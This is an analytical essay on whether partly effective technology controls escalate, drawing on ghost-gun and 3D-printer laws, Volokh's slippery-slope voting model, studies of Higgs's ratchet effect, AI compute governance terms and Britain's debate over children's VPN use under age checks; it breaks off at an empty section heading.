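# Do partly effective technology controls lead to ever stricter ones? Encryption, money laundering, web filtering and AI

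## Partly effective controls and what counts as a ratchet

A technology control is a law or technical barrier that limits who may have a technology or what they may do with it. Examples include export licences for encryption software, identity checks at banks, web filters and limits on the sale of AI chips. Almost none of these controls works completely. Critics have long worried that partly effective controls lead to stricter ones, because people evade a control, the evasion makes news, and legislators respond with a wider or more intrusive rule, which some people then evade too. Defenders reply that most rules are evaded a little and stay as they are, and that when lawmakers do tighten one, they are often responding to a real danger.

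A recent American dispute over home-made guns illustrates both arguments. A "ghost gun" is a home-made firearm without a serial number. Most came from kits of nearly finished parts, which federal law did not count as firearms, so sellers ran no background checks. A federal rule that treated the kits as guns took effect in August 2022. The Trace (2024) found that police in California recovered over 23 percent fewer ghost guns in 2023 than at the 2021 peak. The leading kit maker, Polymer80, went out of business in 2024. Meanwhile, guns 3D-printed from digital files began to turn up at crime scenes. About two dozen police departments recovered a little over 30 of them in 2020 and more than 300 in 2024, according to numbers that the campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety collected and Newsday published.

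In May 2026 New York passed a law that forbids anyone to sell or deliver a 3D printer in the state unless it has "blocking technology" (New York State Senate, *Three-dimensional printers*, 2026). *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) describes how software would compare every design with a digital library of gun parts and reject anything too similar. The mandate begins in 2029 at the earliest. California enacted its own version in September 2026.

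The 2022 kit rule was a partly effective control, meaning a rule or technical barrier that reduces an unwanted activity, though some of it visibly continues. The leak is the share of the targeted activity that continues despite the control. Displacement is the movement of users or suppliers from a blocked route to an open one, which here would mean from kits to printers.

Controls also differ in size, meaning both breadth (how many people and firms a control covers) and depth (how much it monitors or restricts each of them). The kit rule applied to people who made, sold or bought gun kits. The printer law is far broader because it reaches everyone who buys a printer, including the great majority who will never print a gun. It is also deeper because the software must read every file in order to reject one, as Farrar points out in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against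 Ghost Guns*.

A ratchet is a pattern in which a control's failures lead to tightening that is harder to undo than to introduce. The economist Robert Higgs, writing for Econlib, used the term for the growth of government in wars and depressions. He argued that governments gave back much of their wartime expansion when the wars ended, but not all of it, so each crisis left the state permanently larger. Higgs was writing about crises, but his idea that expansion is easier than reversal carries over to partly effective controls.

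### From a leak to a new rule

The process runs in a loop of five steps. The gun case has already gone round once and is well into a second turn.

1. A government adopts a control. American law required serial numbers on guns and background checks on dealers' customers.
2. Some people evade it. Kit makers sold parts that fell just short of the legal definition of a firearm.
3. The failure becomes visible. California police recovered nearly 11,000 ghost guns in 2021, almost seven times the figure of two years earlier.
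4. Officials, campaigners and voters settle on a diagnosis. In this case it was that the legal definition was too narrow.
5. The government adopts a new control, the 2022 rule, and people start looking for what the new rule misses.

Step three is less automatic than it seems, because evasion that nobody counts can do little to prompt stricter controls. When The Trace asked a dozen police departments for ghost-gun figures, several answered that they did not track them. According to the press release reprinted in *Keeping New Yorkers Safe* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul's plan for New York would have required police to report every printed gun they recover. That requirement is sensible, but the count may then rise because the counting got better, and a rising count starts the next turn of the ratchet.

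The diagnosis decides where the loop goes, because people can read the same remainder in at least three ways.

One reading is "too little control", meaning that the kit rule was right but did not go far enough, so the next control should cover the next route. Everytown wrote, "When one criminal window closes, another opens." Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, similarly argued in Hochul's release that bad actors were exploiting every available loophole. Success can also be an argument for tightening. Several officials in the same release cited record lows in shootings and argued that printed guns put those gains at risk.

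Another reading is "the wrong control". *3D Printer Surveillance* (2026), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, takes this view. It argues that the printer mandate repeats the mistake of digital copy protection, which tries to stop a general-purpose computer from doing one particular thing. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that "it's not going to work", since criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. The association supports the legislation anyway, and Decker called it a political statement. Someone who holds this view may still want a different kind of action. Bragg's office, for instance, took two steps that did not affect ordinary printer owners. It got YouTube to update its policies after a suspect said he had learned from a tutorial there, and it persuaded a large design-sharing platform to detect and remove gun files.

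The last reading is "good enough". David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center, which campaigns for gun regulation, told The Trace that under the kit rule recoveries would not drop to zero but that continued enforcement should bring "a continuous, slow decline". Pucino was not arguing against further laws, but a government could respond to that forecast by keeping the rule it has and adding no others.

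We can't tell from the numbers alone which reading is right. The City of New York (2025) reported that its police recovered 17 ghost guns in 2018, 585 in 2022, 394 in 2023, 438 in 2024 and 199 in 2025 up to September. The city called this "a dangerously escalating trend", but it would be at least as fair to say that recoveries peaked in 2022 and have fluctuated since. *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026) relays figures from the California governor's office, which reported that ghost guns recovered as crime guns fell 17 percent in 2025 and 37 percent from 2021. Printed guns without serial numbers are ghost guns too, so if police classified the guns consistently, printed guns have so far replaced only some of the guns that the kit rule removed. The governor's office released these figures in the same announcement as the signing of the printer law.

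### Three things that resemble a ratchet

Like a ratchet, a justified correction follows a failure and makes a rule stricter. The 2022 kit rule is a good candidate for a justified correction. It addressed a specific gap, since Polymer80 had made more than 88 percent of the identifiable ghost guns that police found at crime scenes between 2017 and 2021, and anyone who could legally own a gun could still buy a kit. Unlike a correction, which can be reversed, a ratchet stays in place even if the danger shrinks or the remedy turns out not to work. This can happen even when every step looked reasonable at the time, so a step can be both justified and a ratchet.

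Function creep happens when somebody collects data or builds a system for one job and then uses it for a different one. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative", and therefore disputable, change in what a data-processing system is properly there to do. He adds that such a change looks like more of the same when it is really a change in kind. Function creep does not require an earlier failure. If New York's print-scanning software one day blocked copyrighted toys or protest whistles, two of the worries Farrar records, that would be function creep even if the software stopped every gun. Farrar also notes that no one currently plans to extend the software beyond firearms. Ratchets and function creep can reinforce each other, because a control that has expanded to read every file is tempting to reuse.

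In an arms race, each side improves in response to the other. CBS News' *Radical gun rights movement "3D2A" and 3D printers spark rapid rise* described online designers of printed guns competing with one another to produce better models, and the people who run a blocking system would have to keep adding new shapes to its library. This could go on for years without the controls covering more people or reading more files. It becomes a ratchet when the controlling side can no longer keep up within its existing limits and expands them, for example by requiring approval for every printer's software or extending the law to machines that people already own.

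### Cause, growth and reversal

Three tests follow from the definition of a ratchet. The cause test is whether the earlier control's failure brought about the tightening. The growth test is whether the control's breadth or depth increased. The reversal test is whether loosening has proved harder than tightening, judged by the votes needed, the time taken, or who has to prove the case.

New York's printer law only partly passes the cause test. Officials did blame loopholes. Everytown (2025) reported that recoveries of Polymer80 guns fell 43 percent between 2022 and 2024, while printed-gun recoveries rose nearly 1,000 percent over five years in 20 cities, a pattern consistent with displacement. But the count of printed guns starts in 2020, two years before the federal rule. Decker estimates that the world's stock of 3D printers grew from 30,000 in 2012 to over 3 million, and some models now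 cost a few hundred dollars. Some of the rise in printed guns would surely have happened without the kit rule. Because printers were becoming cheap as the rule took effect, it is very hard to say how much of the rise came from people the rule diverted.

The printer laws meet the growth test, at least on paper, but the reversal test is still open. In New York, a state working group must first recommend standards, and no regulations need follow if it finds the technology infeasible (Public.Law, *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*). California's requirement exempts existing machines and depends on a standard that the standards body ASTM has not written, according to Morales (2026), in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*. Kerry Stevenson, who runs a 3D-printing news site, calls the California law "effectively neutered" in *California Enacts 3D Printing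 Law With Standards Requirement* (2026) and expects the standard never to appear, because gun parts and harmless parts often have the same geometry. But a supplier of shape-matching software told Lieb that the method is mature and ready for this use. Until it is clear which of them is right, the printer laws are only a possible ratchet.

The rival hypothesis is that escalation of this kind is uncommon, and that people notice it because escalating cases make the news while partial controls that stay unchanged for decades do not. Gun laws offer a rough count. Eleven states generally prohibit 3D-printed guns and six more require serial numbers on them, but of these seventeen, only New York and California have gone on to regulate the printer. Other legislatures are considering it, so the count may change. Controls are also sometimes removed, as when the United States dropped most of its limits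 on encryption exports around 2000.

Critics sometimes overstate what theorists of escalation claim. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, describes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022) how opponents of a ban can become supporters of harsh enforcement, but he claims only that one decision sometimes makes another more likely. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June*, he also warns that people may block a good first measure because they fear a bad second one. Higgs complained in Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* that economists had rejected the ratchet because it did not fit every country and period and did not always show up in government spending. The complaint is fair, since a government can gain a great deal of power without spending much. But a hypothesis that allows any number of exceptions is hard to refute, so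 anyone who calls a particular control a ratchet should have to show cause, growth and reversal for that control.

Tightening a control may also be the right decision. Police sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. Leaving the law unchanged after that increase, for fear of where a new rule might lead, would have been hard to justify.

### Terms for the AI cases

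Controls on artificial intelligence raise the same questions but have their own vocabulary. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out much of it. Training is the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of data, and it takes more calculation than any other part of development. Computing power, or "compute", is the capacity to do that calculation, and it comes from thousands of specialised chips working together. Engineers measure the compute that goes into a model in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

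Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They hold what the model has learned, and they fit in files that someone can copy like any others. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

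An export control is a law that forbids sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a government licence. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a seller to identify its customers and assess their risk. Banks have worked under such rules for decades, and a government can also impose them on firms that sell chips or rent out computing power.

Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, because chips are physical objects and a handful of firms dominate the main stages of making them, whereas the others are easy to share. If so, a rule about chips should be evaded less than a rule about model weights. They still list evasion and smuggling-style diversion among the risks of controlling compute. Their safeguards include a periodic review of which computing technologies remain under control, which would give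 officials a regular occasion to loosen a rule as well as to tighten it.

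## Why a widely broken rule can win votes for a stricter one

When many people break a rule, voters sometimes give up on it, but they can also turn to a harsher one, even if nobody changes their mind about whether the original rule was a good idea. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), Volokh calls the shift to a harsher rule an "enforcement need" slippery slope and illustrates it with an imaginary electorate choosing among three marijuana policies. Option 0 keeps marijuana legal, Option A bans it but enforces the ban lightly, and Option B bans it and enforces the ban harshly, with intrusive searches and strict penalties.

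Volokh sorts voters into six groups by how they rank the options. Changing the law takes 55 percent of the vote, a threshold that represents real obstacles such as a second chamber, an executive's signature and a general bias towards the status quo. The table's last four columns show how many percentage points each group adds to the vote for a change.

| Group | Share of voters | Ranking, best to worst | Attitude | 0 to A | A to B | 0 to B | B to 0 |
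|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0, A, B | Restrict marijuana as little as possible | – | – | – | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 0, B, A | A ban is bad, but an ignored ban is worse | – | 20 | – | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | A, 0, B | A light ban is good, a harsh one is terrible | 20 | – | – | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | A, B, 0 | A light ban is best, but any ban beats none | 10 | – | 10 | – |
| 5 | 10 | B, 0, A | Ban it properly or leave it alone | – | 10 | 10 | – |
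| 6 | 30 | B, A, 0 | Restrict marijuana as much as possible | 30 | 30 | 30 | – |
| Total | 100 | | | 60, passes | 60, passes | 50, fails | 50, fails |

A harsh ban can't pass in one step, because only groups 4, 5 and 6 prefer it to legal marijuana. A light ban passes with the votes of groups 3, 4 and 6. Once it is law, the choice is between enforcing the ban and letting people ignore it. Group 2 never wanted a ban, but it prefers a harsh one to an ignored one, so it joins groups 5 and 6 and the harsh ban passes. Half the voters still prefer legal marijuana to the harsh ban, but repeal needs more than half. Group 3 does worst, because its votes helped pass the light ban and it ends up with the option it likes least.

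The slide depends on fairly narrow margins. If six of the twenty points in group 2 belonged to group 3 instead, the light ban would pass more easily, with 66 percent, but the harsh one would get only 54 percent and the law would stay at A. Any shift of more than five points stops the slide. Pollsters rarely ask people to rank their second and third choices, so it would be hard to know beforehand whether a real electorate would slide. The model gives good reason to think that a slide can happen among voters with consistent views, but it doesn't show how often one does.

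Volokh adds that the swing group, group 2, could be only 2 percent of voters. If the six shares were 42, 2, 2, 0, 0 and 54, the harsh ban would fail at first with 54 percent in favor, the light ban would pass with 56, and the harsh ban would then pass with 56. This version is less troubling than it looks because a majority wanted the harsh ban from the beginning. Volokh thinks the first set of numbers is more plausible.

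### What the model assumes

The 55 percent rule stops the law from reverting. Under simple majority rule, legal marijuana and the harsh ban would tie at 50 percent each. If one point moved from group 4 to group 3, 51 percent would prefer legal marijuana to the harsh ban. Voters would repeal the ban, pass the light version again and start the sequence over, a pattern that voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. If one point moved the other way, 51 percent would prefer the harsh ban from the start, and it could pass without the intermediate step. A threshold above 60 percent would block every change in the table. That would protect marijuana users in a country where the drug was legal, but it would make an existing harsh ban very hard to remove.

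Some voters must also have preferences with two peaks, meaning they like both extremes better than the compromise. Volokh contrasts this with a simpler electorate in which 30 percent want no street cameras, 40 percent want a limited system and 30 percent want an extensive one. If all these voters like options less the further they are from their favourite, the moderates can vote with one side to install the limited system and then with the other to keep it limited, so they have no reason to fear that installing it will lead to an extensive one.

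Group 2 has two peaks because its members are assumed to think the ban only slightly unwise but an unenforced law very unwise. Volokh's example is William Howard Taft, the former president who became chief justice. Taft opposed national Prohibition before it was enacted because he thought it would be difficult or impossible to enforce, but he later upheld harsh methods of enforcing it, including warrantless wiretaps. Someone who thought the ban was an outrage would be happy to see people flout it and would rank the options as group 1 does. If all of group 2 felt that way, the harsh ban would get only 40 percent. So the mechanism should be much stronger for controls that opponents consider a nuisance than for controls they consider intolerable.

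The model also holds opinions fixed, which is probably its least realistic feature. If the harsh ban proved unpleasant and another 5 percent of voters came to prefer legal marijuana, repeal would pass with 55 percent. Volokh notes that flagrant violations of Prohibition eventually led many people to favour its repeal. But a new law can also persuade people that the conduct it forbids is wrong, which would speed the slide towards stricter rules.

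Political scientists have looked for a "thermostat" in public opinion, meaning that the public tends to want less of a policy as governments supply more of it. *Policymaking in times of crisis* (Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont, 2025) introduces 14 new studies, two of which bear on this. Richter and Safra's work on French attitudes to defence during the war in Ukraine supports the thermostatic view. Hartzell, however, compared immigration laws with public opinion in Belgium, Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands and found little sign of a backlash. Neither study concerns a technology control, so it is hard to say how far public opinion would correct the kind of slide Volokh describes.

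### Why people back a law they opposed

In a serialised version for The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh suggests several reasons why group 2's attitude may be common. People resent those who break a law and get away with it, and that resentment can distract them from whether the law is any good. Many people also follow rules of thumb, such as that more enforcement is better than less, or that one should persist with a goal after a setback. Politicians also have a motive, because voters tend to see a leader who backs away from a widely broken law as a failure and one who steps up enforcement as determined. Everyone involved also finds it easier to say that the law is a good idea that needs a bit more enforcement than to admit that it was a bad idea.

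A ban may also change who breaks it. Volokh expects a marijuana ban to drive out the most law-abiding dealers and attract criminal ones, while some otherwise law-abiding users quit and others hide their use. Voters then picture a much less sympathetic typical offender. Similarly, a technology control that deters the harmless majority raises the proportion of dangerous people among the remaining users. Officials can then truthfully report that a growing share of those users are criminals, even if the number of criminals has not grown.

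Volokh presents these habits of mind as plausible but does not measure them. Prohibition is also a mixed example, since some voters did not respond as Taft did and gave up on the law instead.

Volokh's best illustration comes from his own 2001 article in favour of red-light cameras, which photograph the driver and number plate of a car that enters a junction on red. The authorities post the ticket to the car's owner, who can escape the fine by showing that somebody else was driving. Some readers pointed out that drivers could defeat the system by wearing floppy hats and large sunglasses. That would create pressure to make owners liable whoever was driving, a rule that many people might have rejected as unfair if someone had proposed it at the start. Volokh doesn't object to owner liability, but he concedes that he had not considered how the cameras might lead to it.

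People who foresee the second step may vote against the first. In the marijuana table, if six points of group 3 did so, the light ban would fail with 54 percent even though 60 percent of voters prefer it to no ban. Volokh calls this loss the "slippery slope inefficiency". One of his remedies is to give an assurance in advance, such as a camera law that explicitly prohibits owner liability.

### When the first control makes the second cheaper

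A second mechanism, the "cost-lowering" slope, does not depend on anyone breaking the law. Volokh imagines a city considering police cameras on street lamps. Twenty percent of residents object to any police filming of the street. Another 20 percent would accept cameras if the police recycled the tapes quickly and used no face recognition. The remaining 60 percent want cameras with face recognition and a permanent archive. But 30 percent of the people in the last two groups think cameras cost too much.

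If someone proposed the full system at the outset, it would get 42 percent of the vote. The limited system passes with 56 percent, 14 points from people who want only that and 42 from people who want more. A few years later the cameras are already up, so their cost is no longer an objection, and 60 percent vote to add face recognition. Taking the cameras down is also less appealing than it was, because the city won't get its money back. Volokh mentions that a city could prevent the second step by buying cameras incompatible with face recognition.

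Besides equipment, a first control can give a government information, experience and legal powers. Gun registration, for example, would give the police a list of owners. If the legislature later banned those guns, an owner's entry on the list might be enough for a judge to grant a search warrant. Volokh observes that confiscation eventually followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but says nobody can be sure registration helped cause it.

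The cost-lowering slope requires the first control to work at least in part, because a gun register that nobody signs does not help the police find guns. The enforcement-need slope requires people to evade the control. A partly effective control can therefore set off both, since the people who comply provide information that makes a stricter rule cheaper to enforce, while evasion by others gives a reason to want one. When only the cost-lowering slope operates, the result fails the cause test for a ratchet.

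### Interventions that breed interventions

Economists in the tradition of Ludwig von Mises describe a third route, in which the side effects of one control create demand for another. Sanford Ikeda's *Dynamics of the Mixed Economy* (1997) analysed the inherent tendency of state intervention in the economy to expand. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2003) retells an example from Mises in which a government caps the retail price of milk. Producers then supply less, and consumers who can't find milk vote for a cap on the producers' costs, such as the price of cows. No one has broken the law. The economist Edward Kane's "regulatory dialectic" is a similar process that does involve avoidance, in which banks find ways around a rule and regulators respond with another.

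The milk example leaves out an obvious alternative, lifting the cap. Consumers will vote for a second cap only if they blame the shortage on the price of cows and not on the first cap. Rizzo and Whitman's main contribution is to examine this step. They argue that slippery slopes in law and policy are "slopes of arguments", because people have to justify each new decision and do so by comparing it with decisions they have already accepted. Whether one decision leads to another therefore depends on which comparisons people find natural.

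Rizzo and Whitman note that an orange is like a banana and a banana is like a cigar, but it doesn't follow that an orange is like a cigar, because the first comparison is about origin and the second is about shape. Views of New York's printer law also depend on the comparison being made. Someone who thinks of a 3D printer as another way to make an untraceable gun will see the law as the natural successor to the rule on gun kits, while someone who thinks of it as a general-purpose machine, as Schneier does, will see a different kind of law.

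Rizzo and Whitman also consider objections to slippery slope reasoning, including that it treats future decision-makers as machines who can't refuse a bad second step. If we can stop now, the objection goes, we can stop later. Volokh answers that "we" are not the same people in both cases. Moderates help form the majority that passes the first step, but a different majority passes the second, and the moderates can't stop it.

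Another objection is that if people later choose the second step, they must like it by then, so today's voters have no grounds for calling it a bad outcome. This is a serious point when a law has changed people's values. It is weaker in Volokh's table, where nobody's values change and half the electorate would still go back to legal marijuana if it could.

They also distinguish a slippery slope argument, which is a prediction, from a slippery slope event, which is the slide itself. A persuasive argument may prevent the event. This makes escalation harder to count, because a legislature that rejected a mild control for fear of a harsh one leaves no escalation to find. This effect partly offsets the bias towards cases that make the news.

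### Do crises leave governments permanently larger?

Robert Higgs's ratchet is the best-known claim of this kind and the one researchers have tested most. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), Higgs gives two main reasons why governments shrink only part of the way back after a war or depression. New agencies and the people who benefit from them resist cuts, and citizens who have lived under wider powers come to see them as normal. The second reason relies on the changes of opinion that Volokh's table rules out.

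Hall and Yonk (2025), in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, point out that the framework covers the range of things government does as well as its size. They cite the growth of the *Federal Register*, the US government's daily journal of rules and notices, from about 9,500 pages in 1950 to 90,402 in 2023. But almost any theory of government growth could explain a long rise like that. To test Higgs's version, researchers have to check whether government stayed larger after a crisis than it would have been without one.

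Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, looked for ratchets in American federal spending since 1800. They first appeared to follow the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression. After Holcombe allowed for war-related spending and for the fact that each year's spending tends to resemble the previous year's, only the ratchets after the First World War and the Depression were still clear. Both occurred close to a lasting increase in the growth rate of spending early in the twentieth century. Holcombe concluded that the more important question was why that underlying rate had increased.

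The economist Tyler Cowen, whose critique Econlib (2014) quotes, made a similar objection using the example of Sweden. It stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet it has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. This is a strong argument against the idea that government needs crises to grow, but a weaker one against Higgs, who never claimed that all growth came from crises.

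Other results are more favourable. Household transfers from the US federal government, such as veterans' benefits, rose from 1.09 percent of national income in 1944 to 5.35 percent in 1946. Beetsma and colleagues (2016) compared years when the defence budget's share of the economy rose with years when it fell. Transfers fell when defence spending rose, but they rose by more for each point that defence spending fell, so the war left them higher. Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano (2024), in *Post-WWII Redistribution in the US*, repeated the analysis, taking account of the business cycle, and found that the ratchet was stronger in booms. In downturns, higher defence spending went with lower revenue and higher transfers. They call this a "reverse ratchet", which is a little misleading because transfers still rose.

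Comparisons across countries have produced weaker and less consistent results. Bologna and Young (2014), in *Crises and Government*, found that banking crises were associated with smaller government and foreign debt crises with larger government, but that most crises had no significant association with either. The journal version, which covers 70 countries from 1966 to 2010, also found mostly insignificant effects, though regulation fell in the ten years after inflation and currency crises. In a book chapter with the same title, currency crises were associated with growth in government, which was larger after ten years than after five. These findings can all be true, because a government can spend more while it regulates less, but they don't establish a general law.

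Bjørnskov and Rode's *And Yet It Grows* (2016) reported "clear evidence" of ratchets in every policy area it examined. The journal version, *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets* (2019), which used data for 69 countries up to 2015, reported only "some evidence". Bjørnskov and Rode found that some crisis policies tended to become permanent whichever party governed afterwards. They thought governments could roll back the public sector, but found no clear evidence that governments did so on average in reaction to anti-crisis policies.

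Findings about regulation matter more for technology controls than findings about spending, because a web filter or an export licence costs the treasury very little. O'Reilly and Powell (2015), in *War and the growth of government*, examined all wars from 1965 to 2010 and found that wars permanently widened the scope of regulation but had no systematic effect on the size of government. This is the best support for Higgs among the cross-country studies, and it supports his objection to tests that look only at spending.

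The evidence from the pandemic is thinner. According to *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste and the Ratcheting Effect*, COVID-related regulatory restrictions in American states grew by 0.41 percent between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72 percent between 2020 and 2021. The count ends during the pandemic, so it can't show that the new rules were permanent. Much of the emergency expansion of American health and welfare benefits was gone by the end of 2024.

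Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont cautiously conclude from their 14 studies that lasting change after a crisis depends on institutions, leaders and political incentives. Hall and Yonk describe one situation in which reversal may be especially unlikely. Yonk and Stamm's study of relations between the United States and China since the 1970s found that each country treated the other's expansions of power as a crisis that called for expanding its own.

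All of these tests begin with a war, a pandemic or an economic crisis, and a leaky rule is not usually a crisis of that kind. A closer test would take many controls that people had evaded and count how many the legislature tightened, left alone or repealed. Volokh asked for such historical research in 2003, including cases in which a slide seemed plausible but never happened. He also warned that it would be difficult, because it is often impossible to tell whether the first step caused the second or the second would have happened anyway.

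## How evasion moves a control: age checks, web blocking and VPNs

Edward Kane developed his theory of the regulatory dialectic in the 1970s and early 1980s, mainly from American banking. Federal rules had capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits since the 1930s. When market rates rose well above the caps, banks competed for deposits with free gifts and extra branches, and money-market funds, which the caps did not cover, offered savers the market rate. Regulators answered some of these moves with new restrictions, and people found ways round those too. Kane argued that avoiders usually adapt faster than regulators do. But avoidance can also be followed by looser rules, as in 1980, when Congress voted to phase the caps out.

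Websites that must check visitors' ages are now going through the same sequence, but much faster, because a teenager can get past a weak check in seconds.

### What closing a route gains

People usually evade a control by several routes at once, and officials have to choose which to close. Closing a route stops only the users who don't move to another one, so:

gain = (share of evasion that uses the route) × (1 − displacement rate)

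The displacement rate is the proportion of a route's users who switch to one that is still open.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 children get past age checks. Of these, 480 give a false date of birth and 150 use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country by sending their connection through a server there. If 60 percent of the children using either route would find another way if it were closed, closing the birth-date route would stop 192 children and closing the VPN route would stop 60.

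The two displacement rates may differ, since a child who installs a VPN may be more determined than one who enters a false birth year. But even if no VPN users switched to another route, closing the VPN route would stop only 150 children. Closing the birth-date route would stop more unless over about 69 percent of its users moved elsewhere.

In the example, 288 children stop giving false birth dates but keep evading. Suppose that half of them turn to VPNs:

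| Route | Before | After the birth-date route closes |
|---|---|---|
| False date of birth | 480 | 0 |
| VPN | 150 | 294 |
| Everything else | 370 | 514 |
| Total still evading | 1,000 | 808 |

Evasion has fallen by almost a fifth, but VPN use has nearly doubled, so anyone who looks only at VPN use will think the policy is failing. The earlier measure worked, and as a result closing the VPN route would now stop about 118 children instead of 60, which strengthens the argument for a VPN rule.

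The formula leaves out the burden on everyone else. A government that wants to stop children entering false birth dates has to make adults give better proof of age. If it also wants to stop children using VPNs to avoid the check, it has to require the same proof from office workers, travellers and anyone else who wants a private connection.

### Britain's argument about VPNs

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires pornography sites, and other services that allow the content it treats as most harmful to children, to use "highly effective" age checks. Acceptable methods include matching a face to a photo ID, estimating age from a selfie, and checking a credit card. Ticking a box or typing a date of birth does not count. The main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025.

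VPN use rose at once and then partly fell back. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a government-commissioned survey report, cites estimates from Ofcom, which enforces the Act. Daily users of VPN apps doubled to around 1.5 million, then dropped to 900,000 by November. These figures do not show how many of the new users were children and how many were adults who did not want to give pornography sites their identity documents.

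In September 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that the government was monitoring the issue, and that services promoting VPNs as a way past age checks could face enforcement, according to Hansard's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2025). In December a peer wanted Ofcom to copy Australia's regulator and make services examine VPN traffic for signs that a user might be a British child. The minister replied that evidence was limited, as Hansard's *Children* (2025) records.

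In January 2026 the Lords voted to make VPN providers check ages and turn children away. The provision never became law, but in February the Prime Minister announced a plan to restrict VPNs for under-16s. In its *response to government plans to limit children’s access to VPNs* (2026), Big Brother Watch objected that providers could enforce such a rule only by checking every user, which would defeat the purpose of a privacy tool. In a press release quoted in TechRadar's *UK government may 'age restrict or limit children’s VPN use'*, the government promised to "close loopholes that put children at risk". The consultation that opened in March asked whether everyone should face an age check to use a VPN, as TechRadar's *'No approach is a silver bullet'* reported.

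Events had followed the ratchet loop as far as its fourth step, the diagnosis, but the loop stopped there. In *Growing up in the online world* (2026), published in July, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote, "We will not ban or age-gate VPNs." It said that children mostly got round checks by simpler means and that many used VPNs for privacy. It added that age checks on VPNs would affect millions of adults and could drive children to riskier VPN services that ignored the rule, which would be another case of displacement.

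In the consultation, 38 percent of respondents thought more education for children should be the priority, and 34 percent chose restricting children's access to VPNs. The gap was narrow and respondents had volunteered their views, so the government could probably have decided the other way without much political trouble.

DSIT also told online services to take robust steps against evasion and asked Ofcom to study how they could detect VPN traffic, which is close to what the peer had proposed in December. It promised another review within a year of new social media restrictions, and further action if evasion became "a significant problem". It did not say how much evasion would be significant, which leaves ministers wide discretion to decide that later.

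### How many children use a VPN to get past a check?

BMG Research surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 through online panels in May 2026. To a nationally representative sample of 2,029, BMG added 270 recent VPN users so that it could study them in detail, then weighted the results to correct for the addition. For most children, a parent started the survey and then handed over the device.

Twenty-six percent of the children said they had used a VPN at some time, and 7 percent of all the children said they used one to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games. Thirty-nine percent said they had got round an age check of some kind. Most of those had pretended to be somebody else, and the most common way was to give a false date of birth. About 53 percent had avoided a check by choosing a different website, app or game, though many of them wanted games or messaging apps rather than adult material.

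Ofcom's VPN figures seem inconsistent because they cover different groups and periods. The 1.5 million and the 900,000 are daily users of all ages, counted some months apart. If the number doubled to reach 1.5 million, it started near 750,000, so about a fifth of the rise remained in November. Ofcom's March 2026 survey of children found that 25 percent of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a VPN in the previous six months, and 29 percent had ever used one. Only 5 percent had used one in those six months to reach content or features meant for older people.

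The survey results are still hard to reconcile with the app counts. About a third of the VPN users in BMG's survey said they used one every day or almost every day. Britain has between five and six million children aged 11 to 17, so that would mean roughly half a million near-daily users, more than half of all the daily app users Ofcom counted in November. App counts exclude VPNs that run in a laptop browser or on a home router, which probably explains part of the mismatch. Some children may also have been unsure what a VPN is.

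The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report on children’s circumvention behaviours online* collects comments from academics, who mostly thought the survey well designed but found problems. Junade Ali, of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, identified an apparent statistical error. BMG had reported that 15 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds used a VPN when no parent reported one in the household, compared with 9 percent of all the children. But 217 of these teenagers had answered without a parent taking part. Among those whose parents did answer, the figure was 9.3 percent, close to the overall rate.

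Other critics worried that respondents might not have answered honestly. Oli Buckley, a professor of cyber security, compared the survey to asking someone to confess to speeding with a policeman in the passenger seat. Ekaterina Hertog, of the Oxford Internet Institute, also thought the true rates could be higher. In the survey, VPN users were more likely than others to see harmful content after getting past a check. The VPN may not have been the cause, because children who are looking for forbidden material have more reason to install one.

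The displacement formula can be applied to the real answers in Ali's figures. Of 890 children who had got round a check, after weighting, 301 said they gave a false date of birth and 93 named a VPN. At the invented displacement rate of 60 percent, closing the birth-date route would stop about 120 children and closing the VPN route about 37. But many children declined to describe their method. When BMG offered a list instead, 27 percent of those who had got round a check, or about 240, chose "settings or tools" that made them appear to be in another country. If all of them had used VPNs, the two routes would be much closer in size. The birth-date route is probably still larger, though by less than some press coverage suggested. Stan (2026) reported in *The UK drops its VPN restrictions plan* that nearly half of the children who dodge a check enter a false date of birth, but the survey's 45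 percent refers only to those who had pretended to be someone older.

Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, concluded from the birth-date figures that too many services have yet to adopt checks that work. For pornography sites, this calls for enforcing the existing rule. Social media would need a new rule, because the Act does not require services to enforce a minimum age of 13 with a strong check.

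### Where the visitors went

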